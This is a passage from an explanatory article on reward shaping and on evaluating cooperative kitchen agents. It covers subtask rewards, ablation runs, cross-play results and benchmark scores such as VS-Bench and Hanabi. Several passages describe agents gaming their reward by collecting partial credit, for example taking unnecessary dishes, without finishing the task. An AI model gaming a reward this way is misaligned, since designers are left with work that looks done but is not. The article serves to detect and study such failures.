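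Partial credit should rise before deliveries do, because cooks have to learn to fill pots before they can deliver soup, so a rise in partial credit alone is not always a bad sign. The designer can check whether the subtasks occur in the proportions the recipe requires. Nine onions, three dishes and three cooked soups are consistent with cooks who have yet to learn the last step, but nine onions and 70 dishes are not. If the proportions are right and deliveries still don't appear, the cooks may have settled into a routine that stops just short of delivery.

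The plots should show the number of events as well as the points. If the designer is fading out the subtask rewards, the points for dishes will fall even if the cooks take just as many.

Many designers save copies of the agents during training and keep the copy with the highest final reward. This is sensible, but some of that copy's measured advantage will be luck. Suppose ten saved pairs of agents are equally good, and the error in each measured average has a standard deviation of 0.3 soups per episode. The highest-scoring pair will then appear to deliver about 0.46 soups more per episode than it does. Testing the chosen pair on new episodes removes this bias.

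### Evaluating, watching and retraining the agents

After training, the designer scores the agents on the final reward alone. According to Bahrpeyma, classical reward shaping still evaluates agents on the original objective. Knox and colleagues advise researchers to report the true return and the shaped return separately.

A close study of ten driving publications found that eight clearly used shaping, but none of the eight described the shaping rewards separately from the true reward. Only three reported the return at all. The others reported measures such as collisions, which are useful but do not show whether the reward or the learning algorithm causes bad driving.

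Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent can also get good results when its reward is bad. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so it looks reliable. If the environment later changes and A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. In the kitchen, cooks may behave well on a floor plan where delivering is easy and start taking dishes repeatedly on a harder one. The designer should test the cooks on several floor plans, ideally including some not used in training.

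Watching episodes can reveal problems that the average score does not show. The designer should look at successes as well as failures, and choose some at random so that the most dramatic ones do not give a false impression. Knox and colleagues suggest testing any suspicious behaviour by editing the episode as little as possible to remove it, then comparing the two scores. Suppose a pair delivers ten soups and takes one unnecessary dish while each soup cooks. If every dish earns 3 points, the episode scores 400, while an edited version with the same deliveries and no unnecessary dishes scores 370. The reward therefore encourages the cooks to take unnecessary dishes, even though this has not yet reduced their deliveries.

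To test a subtask reward, the designer can train new agents without it and compare how many soups they deliver with how many the original agents deliver. If deliveries fall, the reward was helping. If they rise, it was hurting, either by favouring the wrong policy or by making the right one harder to learn. If deliveries stay the same, the reward may be unnecessary, or another reward may encourage the same behaviour. When agents learn nothing without the reward, halving or doubling its weight can be more informative than removing it.

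This takes many training runs. Removing each of the three kitchen rewards in turn, with five runs per version, requires 20 runs, including five with all the rewards. If deliveries vary between runs by a standard deviation of 1 soup per episode, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.6 soups. The designer could be fairly confident only about differences larger than about 1.3 soups.

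Continuing to train the existing cooks without the dish reward takes less compute than training new ones from scratch. If they stop taking extra dishes and deliver more soup, the reward was probably sustaining the bad habit. But this doesn't show whether they needed the reward to learn the task. And if they keep taking extra dishes, they may just have stopped exploring.

When retraining, the designer may also overfit the reward to one algorithm, as many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study did. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for a separate shaping reward. But they would change the true reward only when watching the agents has taught the designer something about what the task should be, such as that mixed soups are worthless.

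### Partners who learned from different rewards

Agents that trained together may rely on habits that fail with other partners. Cross-play can expose this by testing agents with partners they did not train with. In an experiment published in April 2026, Powell and colleagues made the test harder by using partners that had the same final reward but different subtask rewards.

There were six subtask rewards, for placing ingredients, taking dishes, taking soups, and being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. Each had a weight between 0 and 10. The partners learned with a standard algorithm for teams, using random weights the tested agents had not encountered.

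The baseline was an existing method called Trajectory Diversity. It trains a group of cooks to behave differently from one another, and one extra cook to work well with all of them. Only the extra cook is tested. In the baseline, the whole group shares one set of weights.

Powell and colleagues trained ten such groups, each with its own set of weights, and combined the ten extra cooks into an ensemble. At each time step, all ten choose an action, and the ensemble takes the most popular one. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the weights. The most even one divides the range of each weight into ten equal parts, takes one value from each part, and combines the values at random into ten sets. The average final rewards with unfamiliar partners on the three floor plans were:

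| Tested agent | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cook, one set of weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten cooks, all with the same weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten cooks, weights chosen at random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten cooks, weights proposed by a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten cooks, weights a neural network predicted would work well | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
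| Ten cooks, weights spread evenly | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

On Random3, the ensemble with evenly spread weights scored 131.4, more than six times as much as the single cook. But it also had ten times as many trained groups behind it, and its vote could overrule a mistake by any one cook. The ensemble whose cooks all learned from the same weights had these advantages too, and it scored 67.4, so combining ten cooks was enough to more than triple the single cook's score. The fair comparison is between the two ensembles, and it shows a 95 percent gain from changing the weights.

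The experiment does not show why the varied weights helped. Powell and colleagues' explanation is that cooks who learn from different rewards adapt better to partners who did the same. But the ten sets may have included better weights than the baseline's single set, and so produced more capable cooks. The results partly support the second explanation. The random weights varied slightly more than the evenly spread ones by one measure, yet their ensemble scored only 85.6 on Random3, and three of its ten sets led to very poor performance during training. The weights that the neural network chose varied the least of the four, but their ensemble came first on two floor plans and second on the other.

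There is also no result for the baseline with partners trained on its own subtask reward weights. If it did much better with them, the difference in subtask rewards would be a likely cause of its low score, but if it did just as badly, the problem would be unfamiliar partners in general. To separate these explanations, a designer would need to test both ensembles with both kinds of partner and measure how well each cook performs with the partners it trained with.

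Cross-play can show that a pair fails to deliver, but the designer needs separate counts of each event to see whether the cooks were collecting partial credit, getting in each other's way or standing still.

### Scores that count unfinished work

Even an evaluation can make failure look like success if it counts partial credit. In the *VS-Bench* kitchen, half of the 20 points for a delivered soup are partial credit. In a 50-step episode, the best possible pair delivers two soups and earns 40 points. The benchmark scales each model's score so that random actions get 0 and the best pair gets 100.

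The highest score on this scale was 17.1, about a sixth of the best pair's score, by a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from early 2025, but the model probably delivered no three-onion soups. It averaged 7 points per episode, less than the partial credit for one soup. The benchmark doesn't report deliveries separately, so we have to infer them from the scores. The model played ten episodes, with a reported spread of 2.2 points. Delivering a three-onion soup in even one episode would have earned at least 20 points in that episode and made the standard deviation at least 4.3. If the reported spread is the standard deviation across episodes, as the other results suggest, the model delivered no such soup.

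The result of this test shows how a score that includes partial credit can give a false impression of success. It is not evidence that partial credit distorts the final objective, because the models had not been trained on the kitchen's rewards. Newer models may do better.

For another cooperative game in the benchmark, the researchers report both kinds of score. In the card game *Hanabi*, two players build five stacks of cards in order, but each can see only the other's cards. Under the standard rules, a team that loses all its lives before finishing gets zero. The researchers also calculated a more lenient score, which counts the cards a team has placed even if it loses all its lives:

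| Model | Lenient score | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.7 | 1.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 71 percent as high as o3 on the lenient score, but only 12 percent as high on the standard score. Its lenient score shows that it could place cards correctly, but it usually ran out of lives before the end of the game, which lowered its standard score. The benchmark uses the standard score in its main results.

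Some evaluations combine partial and full success into one number, from which neither can be recovered. Suppose a test gives half its score for the average fraction of subtasks completed and half for the share of tasks finished. A team that scores 40 percent may have completed 80 percent of the subtasks in every task without finishing any, or it may have finished 40 percent of the tasks and made no progress on the rest. A designer who wants delivered soup would choose the second team, so the evaluation has to report the share of finished tasks separately.
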